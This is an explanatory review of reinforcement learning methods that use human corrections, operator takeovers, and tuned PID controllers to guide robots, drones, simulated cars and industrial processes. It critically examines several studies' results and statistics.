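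RECAP gives every correction the positive label, whatever the network would have estimated, whereas HIL-SERL evaluates corrections by their results. Amin and colleagues admit that assuming corrections are good is reasonable only if experts always correct well. They add that taking over disrupts the attempt, that even experts vary in quality, and that corrections are poorly suited to improving, for example, overall speed. They use corrections to fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it hasn't found, and they use the robot's own attempts to refine its behavior.

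The robots folded laundry, made double espressos on a commercial machine and assembled cardboard boxes for a factory. RECAP more than doubled successes per hour on espresso and on varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate on both, compared with the same model fine-tuned only on demonstrations. The robots succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on every task except varied laundry, which the researchers measured on button-up shirts because these were among the hardest items. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight.

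It is much harder to say what the corrections achieved. Box assembly used 600 unaided attempts and 360 attempts with corrections in each of two rounds. Successes per hour fell after the first round and doubled in the second, but all of this data went in together. Two other experiments left corrections out:

- On T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 unaided attempts raised successes per hour by 50 percent.
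- On a test of folding a T-shirt with its collar centred and facing up, two rounds of 600 unaided attempts produced 97 percent success from a starting position where the earlier policy often failed.

In the conference version, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) also tested a model trained on demonstrations and corrections but not on the robot's unaided attempts. It did worse than the full method on T-shirts and shorts. They conclude that the relative value of corrections and unaided attempts depends on the task, and that using both generally works best. No test removed only the corrections, so none of RECAP's gains can be credited to them alone. The clearest result is that a robot that already performs a task fairly well can improve considerably without corrections.

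### Operators who are tired or inconsistent

Training with corrections takes a lot of a skilled person's attention. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) ran HIL-SERL on five tasks of its own, and the operator was in control for 54 percent of all training steps and 77 percent of those on towel folding. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that fatigue, uneven reaction times and labour costs make constant supervision impractical as tasks get longer.

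In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 100 videos of robots failing at 52 tasks. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would step in. More than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second. For one operator, 13 percent differed by more than 3.3 seconds, which is long enough for a gripper to close on nothing and move away. The experiment measures timing and does not establish that tiredness caused the differences.

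In GAINS, the agent gets 10 points for success and loses 1 point on the step just before the operator takes over. If the operator's timing varies, the same action in the same state is sometimes penalized and sometimes not. If one action brings 10 points half the time and −1 the other half, and another always brings 4.5, an ordinary $Q$ estimate is 4.5 for both. A GAINS agent learns the whole spread of outcomes and, while exploring, favors actions whose worst outcomes are less bad. GAINS also discards the most optimistic estimates. Zhang and colleagues had seen robots return to bad states even after repeated corrections, and they attribute this to overestimated values, the same problem that Luo and colleagues warned about.

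On four simulated and two real tasks, GAINS achieved a success rate 22 percent higher than RLIF, an earlier method that also learns from whether an operator takes over. On the real tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, GAINS passed 90 percent success within 35 to 60 minutes. The simulated results are weaker evidence about learning from people, because human operators chose only when to step in and trained policies supplied the corrective movements. For the two hardest simulated tasks, where GAINS had its clearest lead, the researchers had trained those policies with GAINS, which may have favoured it. They also did not vary how consistent the operators were, so the improvement could come from learning a spread of outcomes, whatever its cause.

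### Getting more from each takeover

HIL-SERL stores a correction as experience but does not use the fact that the operator thought one was needed. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Tsinghua University, uses the same event in several ways. When the operator takes over, the program lowers the value of up to ten actions the robot had just taken, relative to what a person would have done. This counters the inflated values that rescues can cause. If the operator goes on to succeed, the operator's steps help train a separate value estimate based on successful human experience, and the agent is penalized for valuing human-like actions below that estimate. Operators can also mark a state as beyond recovery.

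Finally, the operator's actions define what the researchers call a fence, a region of movements similar to those a person would make. The agent can look for better actions inside the fence without any penalty for differing from the person, but the program pushes the policy back if it strays outside.

The team tested ReF-HIL on five real tasks with 20 demonstrations each. It reached 90 percent success after 18 to 63 minutes of practice and finished between 91.7 and 100 percent. The separate value estimate and related adjustments mattered most on a long cable-routing task, where removing them cut success from 95 to 46.7 percent. The fence added 18.3 percentage points on cable routing, but on gear assembly the robot did better without it, reaching 100 percent instead of 95 and finishing in about half the time. When the agent also had to stay close to the human action inside the fence, cable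 routing reached 45 percent after 70 minutes, compared with 90 percent without that requirement, in a single run of each.

HIL-SERL succeeded between 0 and 16.7 percent of the time in these tests, far below its 83.67 percent average in the tests by Lin and colleagues and the 100 percent it reached in its creators' tests. The tasks, robots and training budgets differed, and presumably the operators did too. Each new method's lead over HIL-SERL was therefore shown only in one laboratory's setup, and the results can't be used to rank the new methods against each other.

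### Replacing the operator

Liu and colleagues tried to replace live corrections with automatic ones based on a single recorded demonstration. If the robot strays more than 2 centimetres from the nearest point on a moving stretch of the recorded path, their system, AutoSERL, steers it back, unless that point lies behind it. If the robot stops making progress near the target, the system moves it to a safe point and replays the next part of the demonstration. Once the robot completes an attempt with fewer than ten of these interventions, the system switches them off permanently, because the demonstration may not be the best way to do the task.

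After eight minutes of training, AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 attempts at inserting a USB plug and all 50 at inserting a power plug. The same learning algorithm with 20 demonstrations and no interventions succeeded 20 times with the USB plug and never with the power plug. On five of six tasks, AutoSERL also needed no more training time than HIL-SERL to reach a 100 percent success rate.

However, the starting positions did not vary in these tests, and every task involved one held object and one target, conditions in which following a recorded path should work best. A person still chose the recovery points and judged whether each attempt had succeeded. In Lin and colleagues' tests, AutoSERL averaged 73.67 percent. On one task, the gripper closed without picking up a ring, and AutoSERL returned the arm to the recorded path and continued without the ring.

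In UniIntervene++, the system Lin and colleagues propose, a scheduler learns during training which of three controllers to use: the learning policy, a program that steers the robot back towards a demonstration, or a task-specific program that plans movements from the estimated positions of the objects. Because a reliable program could hide the policy's progress, the system regularly runs the policy unaided for a period, and lengthens these periods when the policy does well. On the ring task, the policy's share of control rose from 36 to 91 percent as its success rate rose from 0 to 88 percent.

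Across five tasks, UniIntervene++ averaged 89.67 percent success, with a person in control for 0.77 percent of training steps. But the robot received some form of assistance in 56 percent of steps, mostly from software. Under HIL-SERL, the operator had handled about the same share. When the researchers removed the task-specific program, success fell to zero on both tasks they tried. The system still needed someone's knowledge of how to do the task, but that knowledge was added before training instead of during it.

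*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes up to 96 robots that share one policy and pool their attempts. Experts train the first version of the policy with demonstrations and corrections, and after that the robots learn from each other's actions instead. When a robot fails, the program takes up to three seconds of observations from shortly before the end of the attempt and searches the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments. It then trains the policy more often on what the successful robots did at those moments. The policy never copies actions from failed attempts.

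The resulting policies succeeded in 93.3 to 99.2 percent of attempts across five tasks, on robots that had not collected any of the training data. For packing a phone, success rose from 79.2 to 98.3 percent, or from about 25 failures in 120 attempts to two. Larger fleets generally did better when each robot practised for the same time, as expected with more data. People still reset the scene and labelled each attempt as a success or failure. This work takes less skill than steering a robot arm to recover from an error, but it increases with the number of robots. The approach also needs successful attempts to copy, and on phone packing the experts had already brought the policy to nearly four successes in five.

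## Drones and cars whose operators take control during training

An operator has less time to step in with a drone or car than with an assembly robot, and a late correction may be useless. Two simulator studies tested takeovers, one with drones defending an airport and the other with a car overtaking traffic. Professional operators did not train the agent in either study.

### The airport and its two groups of people

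In *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Islam, Das and colleagues trained five drones to intercept an intruding drone before it reached an airport's restricted zone. A journal version followed in 2025.

Air-defence specialists advised on the simulator, including how the drones fly, what the radar and other sensors can detect and how often they fail, and how an attack unfolds. For example, the radar has a 5 percent chance of missing the intruder in any second. Eleven volunteers, not the specialists, trained the agent. They were recruited through mailing lists for computing students and partner companies, and about 80 percent had no experience of drone control or defence.

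The specialists therefore contributed their knowledge through the design of the task. The study had no comparison agent trained in a simulator built without their advice, so it can't show how much that advice improved the result.

The intruder starts about a kilometre from the zone, and no drone flies faster than 10 metres per second, so an attack takes roughly 100 seconds or more. The intruder passes through three fixed points in the simple scenario and a single random point in the complex one. Each defending drone controls only which way it turns. It observes where the intruder and the zone are relative to itself, over the last three time steps, but does not observe the other four drones.

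The team earns 1 point for stopping the intruder and loses 1 if the intruder gets in. Each drone also gets a shaping reward for closing the distance. Islam and colleagues cite the guarantee that potential-based shaping preserves the best policy, but the formula they print leaves out the discount factor. Since they trained with $\gamma = 0.99$, the guarantee holds only approximately.

The volunteers had a better view than the drones because they watched a map of the whole scene. They clicked to set points for a drone to fly to, and when it had no points left, control went back to the agent.

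### How the volunteers' episodes enter training

The volunteers first controlled all five drones themselves, which produced 500 full demonstrations for the complex scenario. They then supervised drones run by an already trained agent and took over when they chose to, which produced 500 corrected episodes. Islam and colleagues put the trained agent's own win rate at about 85 percent. They kept only episodes that ended in a win.

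A new agent then started from scratch with these episodes in one store and its own experience in another, much as HIL-SERL does with assembly robots. Each update used 64 records, 30 percent from the volunteers' episodes and 70 percent from the agent's own, or about 19 and 45. On the volunteers' records, training added a penalty:

$$J_E = \max_a\big[\,Q(s,a) + l(a_E,a)\,\big] - Q(s,a_E)$$

Here $a_E$ is the turn the volunteer's drone made, and $l$ is 0 for that turn and 0.8 for the other one. Suppose the volunteer's drone turned left, and the agent values left at 0.3 and right at 0.2. The larger bracket is $0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0$, so the penalty is $1.0 - 0.3 = 0.7$. The penalty falls to zero only when the agent values left at least 0.8 more than right, which is a large gap when winning earns 1 point. The usual $Q$-learning updates continue alongside the penalty and move both values towards the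 observed outcomes.

In the simple scenario, with demonstrations from a trained agent, raising the share from 30 percent to 50 or 70 percent gave similar results. Increasing the number of available demonstrations from 2,500 to 5,000, and again to 10,000, brought significant gains.

### Full demonstrations compared with corrections

When the volunteers controlled all the drones, they won 62 percent of episodes in the simple scenario and 64 percent in the complex one. A hand-written program that chased the intruder won 60 and 53 percent. The unaided agent did much better than the volunteers whose examples were meant to help it, winning about 90 and 80 percent.

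In the simple scenario, a new agent given 2,500 demonstrations from an already trained agent passed 90 percent after 1,600 training episodes, whereas the unaided agent took about 3,500. Replacing 500 of those demonstrations with volunteers' episodes made no significant difference.

Corrections did much better in the complex scenario. An agent trained with the 500 corrected episodes passed 80 percent after about 1,000 training episodes. Islam and colleagues say in one place that the unaided agent took 3,500 episodes and in another that it took "5,000 or more", so the corrected agent needed about two-sevenths as many by the first figure and one-fifth or less by the second. Neither comparison includes the earlier training of the agent that the volunteers corrected. A project that doesn't yet have a competent agent would have to train one first.

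Islam (2024), in a master's thesis with the same title, gives final results for the complex scenario, averaged over five training runs:

| Help during training | Final win rate | Area under the learning curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 0.69 |
| 500 full demonstrations by volunteers | 84% | 0.74 |
| 500 demonstrations by a trained agent | 86% | 0.75 |
| 500 episodes of a trained agent with volunteers' corrections | 95% | 0.85 |

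The last two rows make the fairest comparison because a trained agent flew in both, and the rows differ only in the volunteers' corrections. Those corrections raised the win rate by 9 percentage points. Full demonstrations by volunteers were no better than demonstrations by the trained agent, which took no human time.

Some of these numbers may be wrong. The thesis reports 74.18 percent, with a standard deviation of 9.80, for the unaided agent in both scenarios. Two separate experiments are unlikely to match to the second decimal, so one row is probably a copying mistake. Both rows also conflict with the text, which gives 90 and 80 percent. The text gives the gain from corrections over no help as 10 percent, but the table implies 21 percentage points.

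The statistics also changed between the preprint and Islam's thesis. The preprint found a significant advantage for full demonstrations over no help. With five runs per method, the test it used can't produce a statistic above 25, but the preprint lists values as high as 2,050, so it must have counted many points on each learning curve as separate experiments. Islam's thesis recalculated the tests run by run. Full demonstrations still sped up learning but no longer had a significant effect on final performance. Corrections easily passed the stricter test, because all five corrected runs finished ahead of all five unaided runs and all five runs with full demonstrations.

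### How weaker players can still help

Volunteers who win 64 percent of their episodes can improve an agent that ends up winning 95 percent, partly because the filter removes their losses. This makes the training data better than their average play. As in HIL-SERL, the agent can also improve on a clumsy but successful example through its own practice.

The volunteers also took the drones to places the agent rarely went. They could see the whole map, and they spread the five drones across it, while each agent-controlled drone mostly chased the intruder. The volunteers' routes were longer but might work in the configurations where the trained agent fails. Corrected episodes, which combined both styles, covered 2,761 more distinct positions than full demonstrations and 4,116 more than the trained agent's episodes.

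Islam and colleagues think this variety is the main reason corrections worked. That is plausible, but they did not test its effect separately. Corrected episodes also contained more competent flying than the volunteers managed alone, which could explain some of the gain.

### Operator workload

After each round, the volunteers filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task feels. They rated correcting as less mentally demanding, less rushed, less frustrating and less effortful than full control, and felt they had done better at it. Their ratings of physical demand did not differ.

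These results are hard to interpret because everyone did full control first and corrections second. By the second round, they had played at least 30 episodes and knew the controls. Participants also had to say how demanding the task was "compared to the previous round", which makes little sense after the first round. Only 11 of the 30 people who agreed to take part finished. The analysis also used a test for separate groups, although the same people did both rounds.

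Correcting a drone team that wins 85 percent of the time is probably less tiring than flying all five drones, but it is unclear from the study how much of the difference came from the method and how much from practice.

### Taking the wheel in a driving simulator

In *Toward Human-in-the-loop AI* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2023), 40 people aged 21 to 34 supervised a simulated car. The agent steered along a two-lane road, overtaking vehicles and avoiding pedestrians, and a crash ended the attempt. A person took full control by turning the steering wheel more than five degrees. Control returned to the agent when the wheel angle had not changed for 0.2 seconds.

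The value estimate $Q$ learns from whatever action the car took, as in HIL-SERL. The policy also learns to copy the person's steering, with a weight that Wu and colleagues recalculate as training goes on:

$$\omega = \lambda^k\,\Big\{\max\big[\exp\big(Q(s,a_{\text{human}}) - Q(s,a_{\text{agent}})\big),\,1\big] - 1\Big\}$$

Here $k$ is the number of the training episode and $\lambda$ is slightly below 1. If $Q$ is 0.5 higher for the person's steering than for the agent's own choice, the part in braces is $e^{0.5} - 1 \approx 0.65$. If $Q$ is lower for the person's steering, the weight is zero and the policy doesn't copy it. With $\lambda = 0.99$, the same advantage of 0.5 has a weight of only about 0.09 after 200 episodes. The person's influence therefore shrinks as training goes on and as the agent catches up. The weak point is that the weight depends on the agent's own estimate of how good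 the advice is, and that estimate is poor early in training.

Ten licensed drivers each guided an agent during 500 training episodes, watching only 30 of every 100. These episodes lasted 93 steps on average, compared with 44 for the same algorithm without human guidance. The 93-step average overstates what the agents learned, because the drivers were steering for about 15 percent of those steps.

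Tests in five new traffic scenarios, with nobody at the wheel, are better evidence:

| Training method | Successful tests |
|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' method | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning without a person | 84.6% |
| DAgger | 84.6% |
| Takeovers that update only $Q$ | 76.9% |
| Imitation of recorded driving | 73.1% |
| Takeovers copied with a fixed weight | 65.3% |

Two of the three reinforcement learning methods with takeovers did worse in testing than reinforcement learning without human help, even though both had looked better during training. Wu and colleagues suspect that people's poor actions disrupted the agent's learning. The percentages would fit 26 test runs per method, in which case the unaided agent failed four times and the best method never failed, a promising but not large difference.

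Another experiment started with an agent that could already drive. Fifteen people guided it for ten episodes, and it then drove 20 more alone. Its average reward in those 20 episodes was 0.92 with Wu and colleagues' method but 0.19 when takeovers updated only $Q$. Raising the value of the person's action doesn't help if the policy has settled on a different action and makes only small adjustments around it.

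### Whether the driver's skill matters

Wu and colleagues found no significant difference between practised and unpractised participants, or between people with and without a driving licence. They conclude that trainers don't need expertise, which is a stronger claim than the data support.

Over the whole training session, agents averaged −0.21 (SD 0.14) with practised trainers and −0.48 (SD 0.17) with unpractised ones, and the reported p-value was 0.11. If the standard deviations measure variation between people, a gap this large between two groups of ten would normally be statistically significant. The licence comparison had only five people in each group, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

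The groups also differed in other ways. The practised trainers had all guided agents in the first experiment and all held driving licences, while half of the unpractised trainers had no licence. The results do suggest that novices can be useful. Their agents did much better during training than the unaided one, which averaged −1.14, although the scores of the novices' agents again include the novices' own driving. The experiment included no professional drivers, so it doesn't show whether they would be better trainers.

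Regular breaks seemed to do little harm to training. The ten practised trainers steered for 15 percent of steps with breaks and 25 percent when they watched continuously, but the agents ended at about the same level. Participants also reported a lower workload with breaks.

### Late, needless and missing takeovers

Later driving studies differ in how the person influences training. In *Interactive Double Deep Q-network* (2025), the weight on human actions starts at 1 and falls to 0 over training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) use no task reward in *From Learning to Mastery*. During a takeover, their program gives the person's action a value of 1 and the agent's rejected action a value of −1, then spreads these values to situations where nobody intervened. They trained agents this way in simulation and on a real unmanned ground vehicle. An agent that learns only from takeovers depends heavily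 on people intervening at the right moments.

Training with a little human help may also work less well than training with none. In *Learning from Human Driving* (2026), limiting human intervention to 1,500 frames lowered performance, possibly below that of an earlier system. Typical interventions lasted 2,000 to 3,000 frames, so the cap may have left the program with too few examples to learn when a person would take over.

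Chen Lv, who supervised the 2023 driving study, later studied the same problem with data from real roads. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected records of 11,162 takeovers by drivers and safety testers in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. More than a third involved navigation, such as a missed turn, and 22 percent were to avoid obstacles. The researchers warn that drivers sometimes take over when the car's plan was fine, and sometimes only after the car should already have reacted. A car trained to copy the late takeovers would learn to react just as late.

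The program creates alternative versions of each takeover in which the driver's manoeuvre starts 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier, along with variations on the car's own plans. A second network, trained on normal driving and takeover records, scores the alternatives. For the six seconds before a takeover, the program replaces the recorded path if an alternative scores clearly higher, which happened about a third of the time. The driving model then learns to imitate the resulting paths.

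On 587 reconstructed traffic scenes, the original model succeeded 70.87 percent of the time. Copying the recordings raised this to 75.30 percent, and copying the edited versions raised it to 81.60 percent. In a separate comparison, limiting shifts to half a second gave a success rate of 75.25 percent, and allowing up to 2.5 seconds gave 81.48 percent. This suggests many drivers could usefully have acted a second or two sooner, although the study didn't measure when they noticed the problem.

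*Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a rule-based program instead of a human expert, partly because the program behaves consistently. It has complete information about the simulated traffic and takes over when, for example, it predicts a collision within one second. The researchers also trained the driving model to produce warnings during the second before each takeover. The model's benchmark driving score rose by 4.93 points to 89.72, and its average time to a possible collision rose by 11.76 percent. These results don't show whether a human supervisor would have stepped in at the same moments.

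### Do corrections keep people in authority?

Islam and colleagues say they use corrections partly "to maintain the exercise of authority and direction by humans". Their software gives an operator's commands priority over the agent's, so the operator can override a drone. But the operator has to notice in time that the drone is about to do something wrong.

The airport study measured how often agents won when flying unsupervised after training, and how hard the volunteers felt they had worked. It did not record how many of the agent's mistakes the volunteers caught, how quickly they caught them, or how often they overrode a drone that was right. The volunteers could also pause the simulation to think, which nobody can do during a real attack.

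The volunteers in the drone simulator never had to make the most important kind of human judgement, which is deciding whether a target is a threat. To explain why people should stay involved, Islam and colleagues describe a security system that mistakes a routine police patrol for an intruder, when a human operator would recognise the patrol. But every episode in their simulator has a hostile drone, and the agent earns its point by stopping it. University review boards approved the work with participants in both simulator studies, but that approval doesn't show whether operators could supervise such drones safely.

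A lower workload isn't necessarily better either. Islam warns in a thesis that relying too much on an agent could create a false sense of security and make operators less alert. Over 40 episodes, an operator can expect to see six failures from an agent that wins 85 percent of the time, but only two from an agent that wins 95 percent. Better agents therefore give their supervisors less practice at spotting mistakes. The same concern applies to UniIntervene++, in which Lin and colleagues let software decide when to correct the robot and keep a person as a safety backup.

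The rules for handing control back to the agent matter too. In Wu and colleagues' simulator, a driver who held the wheel at a steady angle through a long bend could lose control to the agent after 0.2 seconds, which would be dangerous on a real road. The shrinking weight in their formula is less of a concern because it affects only what the agent learns, and the person can still take full control even in the last episode.

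Ren and colleagues' road data show that real supervisors intervene, but probably often late. The data can't show how often supervisors miss an error completely, because the car saves a recording only when someone takes over. Researchers could measure this in a simulator by planting errors, such as a drone turning to intercept a police aircraft, at unpredictable moments and counting how many the operator stops before it is too late.

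## Industrial control, where the expert is a tuned controller

Human supervisors get tired, react late and can answer only so many questions an hour. In factories and power stations, engineers have already built much of what they know into controllers, which are devices or programs that keep a temperature, level or speed on target. A learning agent can query a controller at every step of training without taking up anyone's time.

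### What a tuned controller contains

The most common type is the PID controller, short for proportional, integral and derivative. Billions are running in everything from laptop fans to nuclear power plants, according to Sundström, Hägglund and colleagues (2024), in *Reference Implementation of the PID Controller*. The controller computes its output from three terms:

$$u(t) = K_P\,e(t) + K_I \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_D\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

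Here $e$ is the error, the gap between the target and the measurement, and $u$ is the setting, such as a heater's power. Suppose a tank should be at 70 °C but is at 67 °C. The proportional term adds heat in proportion to the 3-degree gap. On its own it would leave the tank slightly too cold, because the tank is always losing heat and the term adds none when the gap is zero. The integral term keeps growing until the gap closes. The derivative term cuts the heat when the temperature is rising fast, which limits overshoot.

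The engineer's knowledge is in the target and the three gains $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$. Plants that make chemicals in batches have another layer, the operation recipe. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (Brandner and Lucia, 2025) illustrates this with a tank. The recipe starts the pump at a set rate, waits for the tank to reach a set level, holds that level for a set time, then opens the outlet by a set percentage until the level has dropped far enough. Experts usually choose these numbers from experience and by trial and error.

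A controller in daily use may still be badly tuned. Desborough and Miller's *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring* describes data that Honeywell collected around 2000 on 26,000 PID controllers. Only 32 percent performed acceptably or better. Another 36 percent were in manual mode or stuck at a limit for much of the time, although for some this was normal. The figures are old, but they are a good reason to test what happens when an agent learns from a mediocre controller.

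### Five ways to use the controller

*When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, 2026) compared five methods of guiding an agent with a controller. All five used the same learning algorithm, and all the tasks were simulated.

- Choosing the higher-valued action: at each step, the program estimates $Q$ for the controller's action and for the agent's own, and takes the higher. In *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which introduced the method, the share of expert actions rose at first, as training corrected inflated values for the agent's own actions. In most cases it then fell as the agent improved.
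- Handing over partway: the controller starts each attempt and the agent finishes it, with the handover moving earlier during training, as in the 20-choice task. The method comes from *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022).
- Starting with the expert: the controller makes every decision for a fixed first part of training, and then the agent takes over completely. After that, the controller influences the agent only through the stored records of what it did.
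- Adding a bounded adjustment: the controller always acts, and the agent adds a limited correction, an idea from *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (2018). If the controller sets the throttle to 0.2 and the limit is 0.3, the agent can choose anything from −0.1 to 0.5.
- Mixing by confidence: the program picks between the two actions at random, with odds that depend on their estimated values and on how certain those estimates are. Berthelot and colleagues designed this method, called EDGE.

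EDGE trains several networks to estimate $Q$. It gives each action a cautious score $\check Q$, the lowest estimate minus $\kappa$ times the spread between the highest and lowest. The probability of using the controller's action is then

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\check Q_{\text{expert}} - \check Q_{\text{agent}})/\tau}}$$

Suppose two networks value the controller's action at 9 and 10 and the agent's at 6 and 12. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the cautious scores are $9 - 0.5 = 8.5$ and $6 - 3 = 3$. With $\tau = 5$, the controller acts about 75 percent of the time, and the agent tries its own action the other 25 percent.

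A PID controller's output depends on the error it has accumulated, which an outside observer can't see. Berthelot and colleagues therefore added the controller's internal memory to the agent's observations in all five methods. When they removed it from EDGE, the score on an aircraft task fell by about 70 percent.

### Four tasks with very different results

In the aircraft task, a plane has to fly a circle at a set altitude, and a crash ends the attempt. The four-tank task uses two pumps to control the levels in the lower two of four connected tanks. The other tasks are heating a glass furnace and making a simulated cheetah run. The cheetah's expert is a fixed rhythm of leg movements instead of a PID controller.

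Berthelot and colleagues trained each method 100 times per task, or 50 times on the cheetah, with a million steps per run. They then averaged the middle half of the scores. The controller's scores are plain averages of 16 to 20 runs.

| Method | Aircraft (max. 10,000) | Four tanks (max. 500) | Glass furnace (max. 5,760) | Cheetah (max. 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 4,766 | 246 | 4,315 | 291 |
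| Agent without guidance | −6,099 | 243.1 | 5,406 | 666.9 |
| Higher-valued action | 9,536 | 239.4 | 5,413 | 813.5 |
| Handing over partway | 9,291 | 239.0 | 5,405 | 817.5 |
| Starting with the expert | 9,651 | 237.2 | 5,409 | 773.5 |
| Bounded adjustment | 3,211 | 250.4 | 5,424 | 738.8 |
| Mixing by confidence | 9,409 | 242.7 | 5,416 | 751.2 |

Guidance helped greatly on the aircraft task. The controller performed poorly because its fixed settings don't suit a constantly changing heading, but four of the five methods roughly doubled the controller's score. The unaided agent probably crashed too early to learn much about steady flight. The rhythm used to guide the cheetah was an even weaker expert relative to what agents could learn, but it still raised the final score by up to 23 percent.

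On the other two tasks, guidance added little. Berthelot and colleagues write that no guided method beat the unaided agent by more than about 1 percent on either task, but their table shows a 3 percent gain for the bounded adjustment on the four tanks. The largest gain on the furnace was 0.3 percent. On the four tanks, three of the other guided methods did significantly worse than the unaided agent.

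The paper also says that no guided agent beat the controller on these two tasks, and it recommends using the controller directly. This is reasonable for the four tanks, where the 250.4 is well within the uncertainty of the controller's average. But the furnace results contradict it, because every trained agent, including the unaided one, scored about 25 percent higher than the controller. A trained agent is therefore the better choice for this furnace, but since the unaided agent also achieved this gain, there is little reason to build the controller into training.

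The researchers tuned the PID controllers with a standard automatic procedure, which switches a control back and forth, measures the resulting oscillation and converts it into controller gains. No plant engineer tuned any of the controllers, and the researchers say a specialist would probably have done better on every task. Better controllers would leave the agent less room to improve on them, so the aircraft result may overstate how much a well-run plant could benefit.

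### Three ways guidance fails

Berthelot and colleagues describe a problem they call the critic blind spot. When the program always takes the higher-valued action and that keeps being the controller's, the agent's own action is never tried. The estimate of that action's value goes out of date, but training still uses it to improve the policy. They attribute the 1.5 percent loss on the four tanks under this selection rule to the blind spot.

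The evidence is thin. The loss did not appear on the furnace, so the researchers narrowed their prediction to controllers that reach at least about 90 percent of what an agent can achieve, which leaves only one task that supports it. Two other methods, handing over partway and starting with the expert, also scored slightly lower on the four tanks. Neither compares values in this way, so something other than that comparison may have held back all three methods.

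A bounded adjustment can be too small to correct a weak controller. This explains why the method scored about 6,000 points less than the others on the aircraft task, but not why it scored less than the controller alone, since an adjustment of zero would have matched the controller. The gap between the method and the controller could be due to chance, because the controller's score varied a lot between runs. On the four tanks, the same limit was an advantage. The agent performed as well as the controller from the first evaluation, while the other methods needed hundreds of thousands of steps to catch up.

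Starting with the expert fails when the expert is badly tuned during training, because the stored records then contain poor behaviour and the agent, once it has taken over, can't query the controller again. Berthelot and colleagues tested this by mistuning the aircraft's controller. Starting with the expert scored −6,590 and mixing by confidence scored −4,745, a statistically clear difference, but neither agent learned to fly acceptably. With a properly tuned controller, mixing by confidence reached about 6,230 in the same 300,000 training steps.

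### Choosing a method

Berthelot and colleagues turn these results into a rule based on three things an engineer should know before training: how well the controller performs compared with a trained agent, whether failure ends the attempt, and what disturbances to expect.

| Situation | Recommended | Known to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Controller at 90% or more of the agent's level, failure doesn't end the attempt | Bounded adjustment | Higher-valued action |
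| Controller at 60% or less, failure doesn't end the attempt | Higher-valued action, handing over partway | Bounded adjustment |
| Failure ends the attempt | Handing over partway, mixing by confidence | Bounded adjustment |
| Controller badly tuned during training | Handing over partway, mixing by confidence | Starting with the expert |
| Noisy sensors or biased actions in use | Bounded adjustment | None listed |

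The first three rows assume a well-tuned controller and no disturbances during use. With noisy sensors or biased actions, the bounded adjustment was the only method that kept a positive score on the aircraft task, although it scored low in calm conditions. The rule does not cover the furnace's controller, which at 80 percent falls between the first two rows, or a badly tuned controller that faces disturbances during use.

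Measuring the controller's quality is also difficult. The paper defines it as the controller's score divided by the unaided agent's, which would be negative for the aircraft. The published percentages instead match the controller's score divided by the best score of any trained agent, which an engineer knows only after trying the methods. Berthelot and colleagues suggest using a short pilot run or a published result on a similar task, and treating the controller as weak if neither is available. The rule comes from the same four tasks that support it, so it still needs testing on new ones.

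### Letting the agent tune the controller

*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes many systems that leave the PID controller in place and use reinforcement learning to improve it. Brandner and Lucia's agent uses the current state of the plant to choose the numbers in the batch recipe and the controller's gains. It makes far fewer decisions per batch than an agent that sets every valve directly, and operators can still read the recipe. In a simulated polymer reactor, the method performed nearly as well as an optimal controller.

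*Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical reason for this arrangement. The researchers trained each algorithm 50 times on a simulated industrial machine with three controls. With TD3, the best of the three algorithms, some runs solved the task and others ended in a bad strategy, depending on the random starting point. The researchers then copied two constant settings from the best agent and let a retuned PID controller handle the third control. This combination scored −203.46, compared with −204.92 for the best agent and −291.56 for a PID controller with neutral settings.

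The researchers' employer funded the work. The comparison also leaves out the simpler option of trying the four combinations of extreme settings. An engineer who did this would have found the agent's settings without reinforcement learning, because each was at one end of its allowed range.

### Advice with a stated certainty

Engineers may have useful knowledge that no controller contains, but be unsure of it. In *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, Dagenais and David (2025) let an adviser rate situations from −2 to +2 and attach an uncertainty $u$ between 0 and 1. They want to help software engineers find long sequences of changes to design models, but they tested the method on a 144-square grid where an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole.

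The program splits each piece of advice into belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$, which add up to 1. For the rating in position $j$ on a scale of $n$,

$$b = \frac{j-1}{n-1}(1-u), \qquad d = 1 - u - b$$

A +2 for the goal with $u = 0.5$ gives a belief of 0.5 and no disbelief. The program combines this with the agent's policy, which at first gives each of the four directions a probability of 0.25. When the agent is next to the goal, its probability of stepping onto the goal rises to about 0.35. With $u = 0$, it would rise to 0.57. A −2 with $u = 0$ reduces the probability of stepping onto a square to zero, so a confident mistake could close off the only good route.

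In 10,000 attempts, the unadvised agent reached the goal about 700 times on average. With fully certain advice on a tenth of the squares, it succeeded 9,768 times. Successes fell to 6,121 at an uncertainty of 0.4 and to 1,126 at 0.8. With fully certain advice on only a twentieth of the squares, the agent still succeeded 8,051 times. At uncertainties of 0.6 and above, the improvements were not statistically significant.

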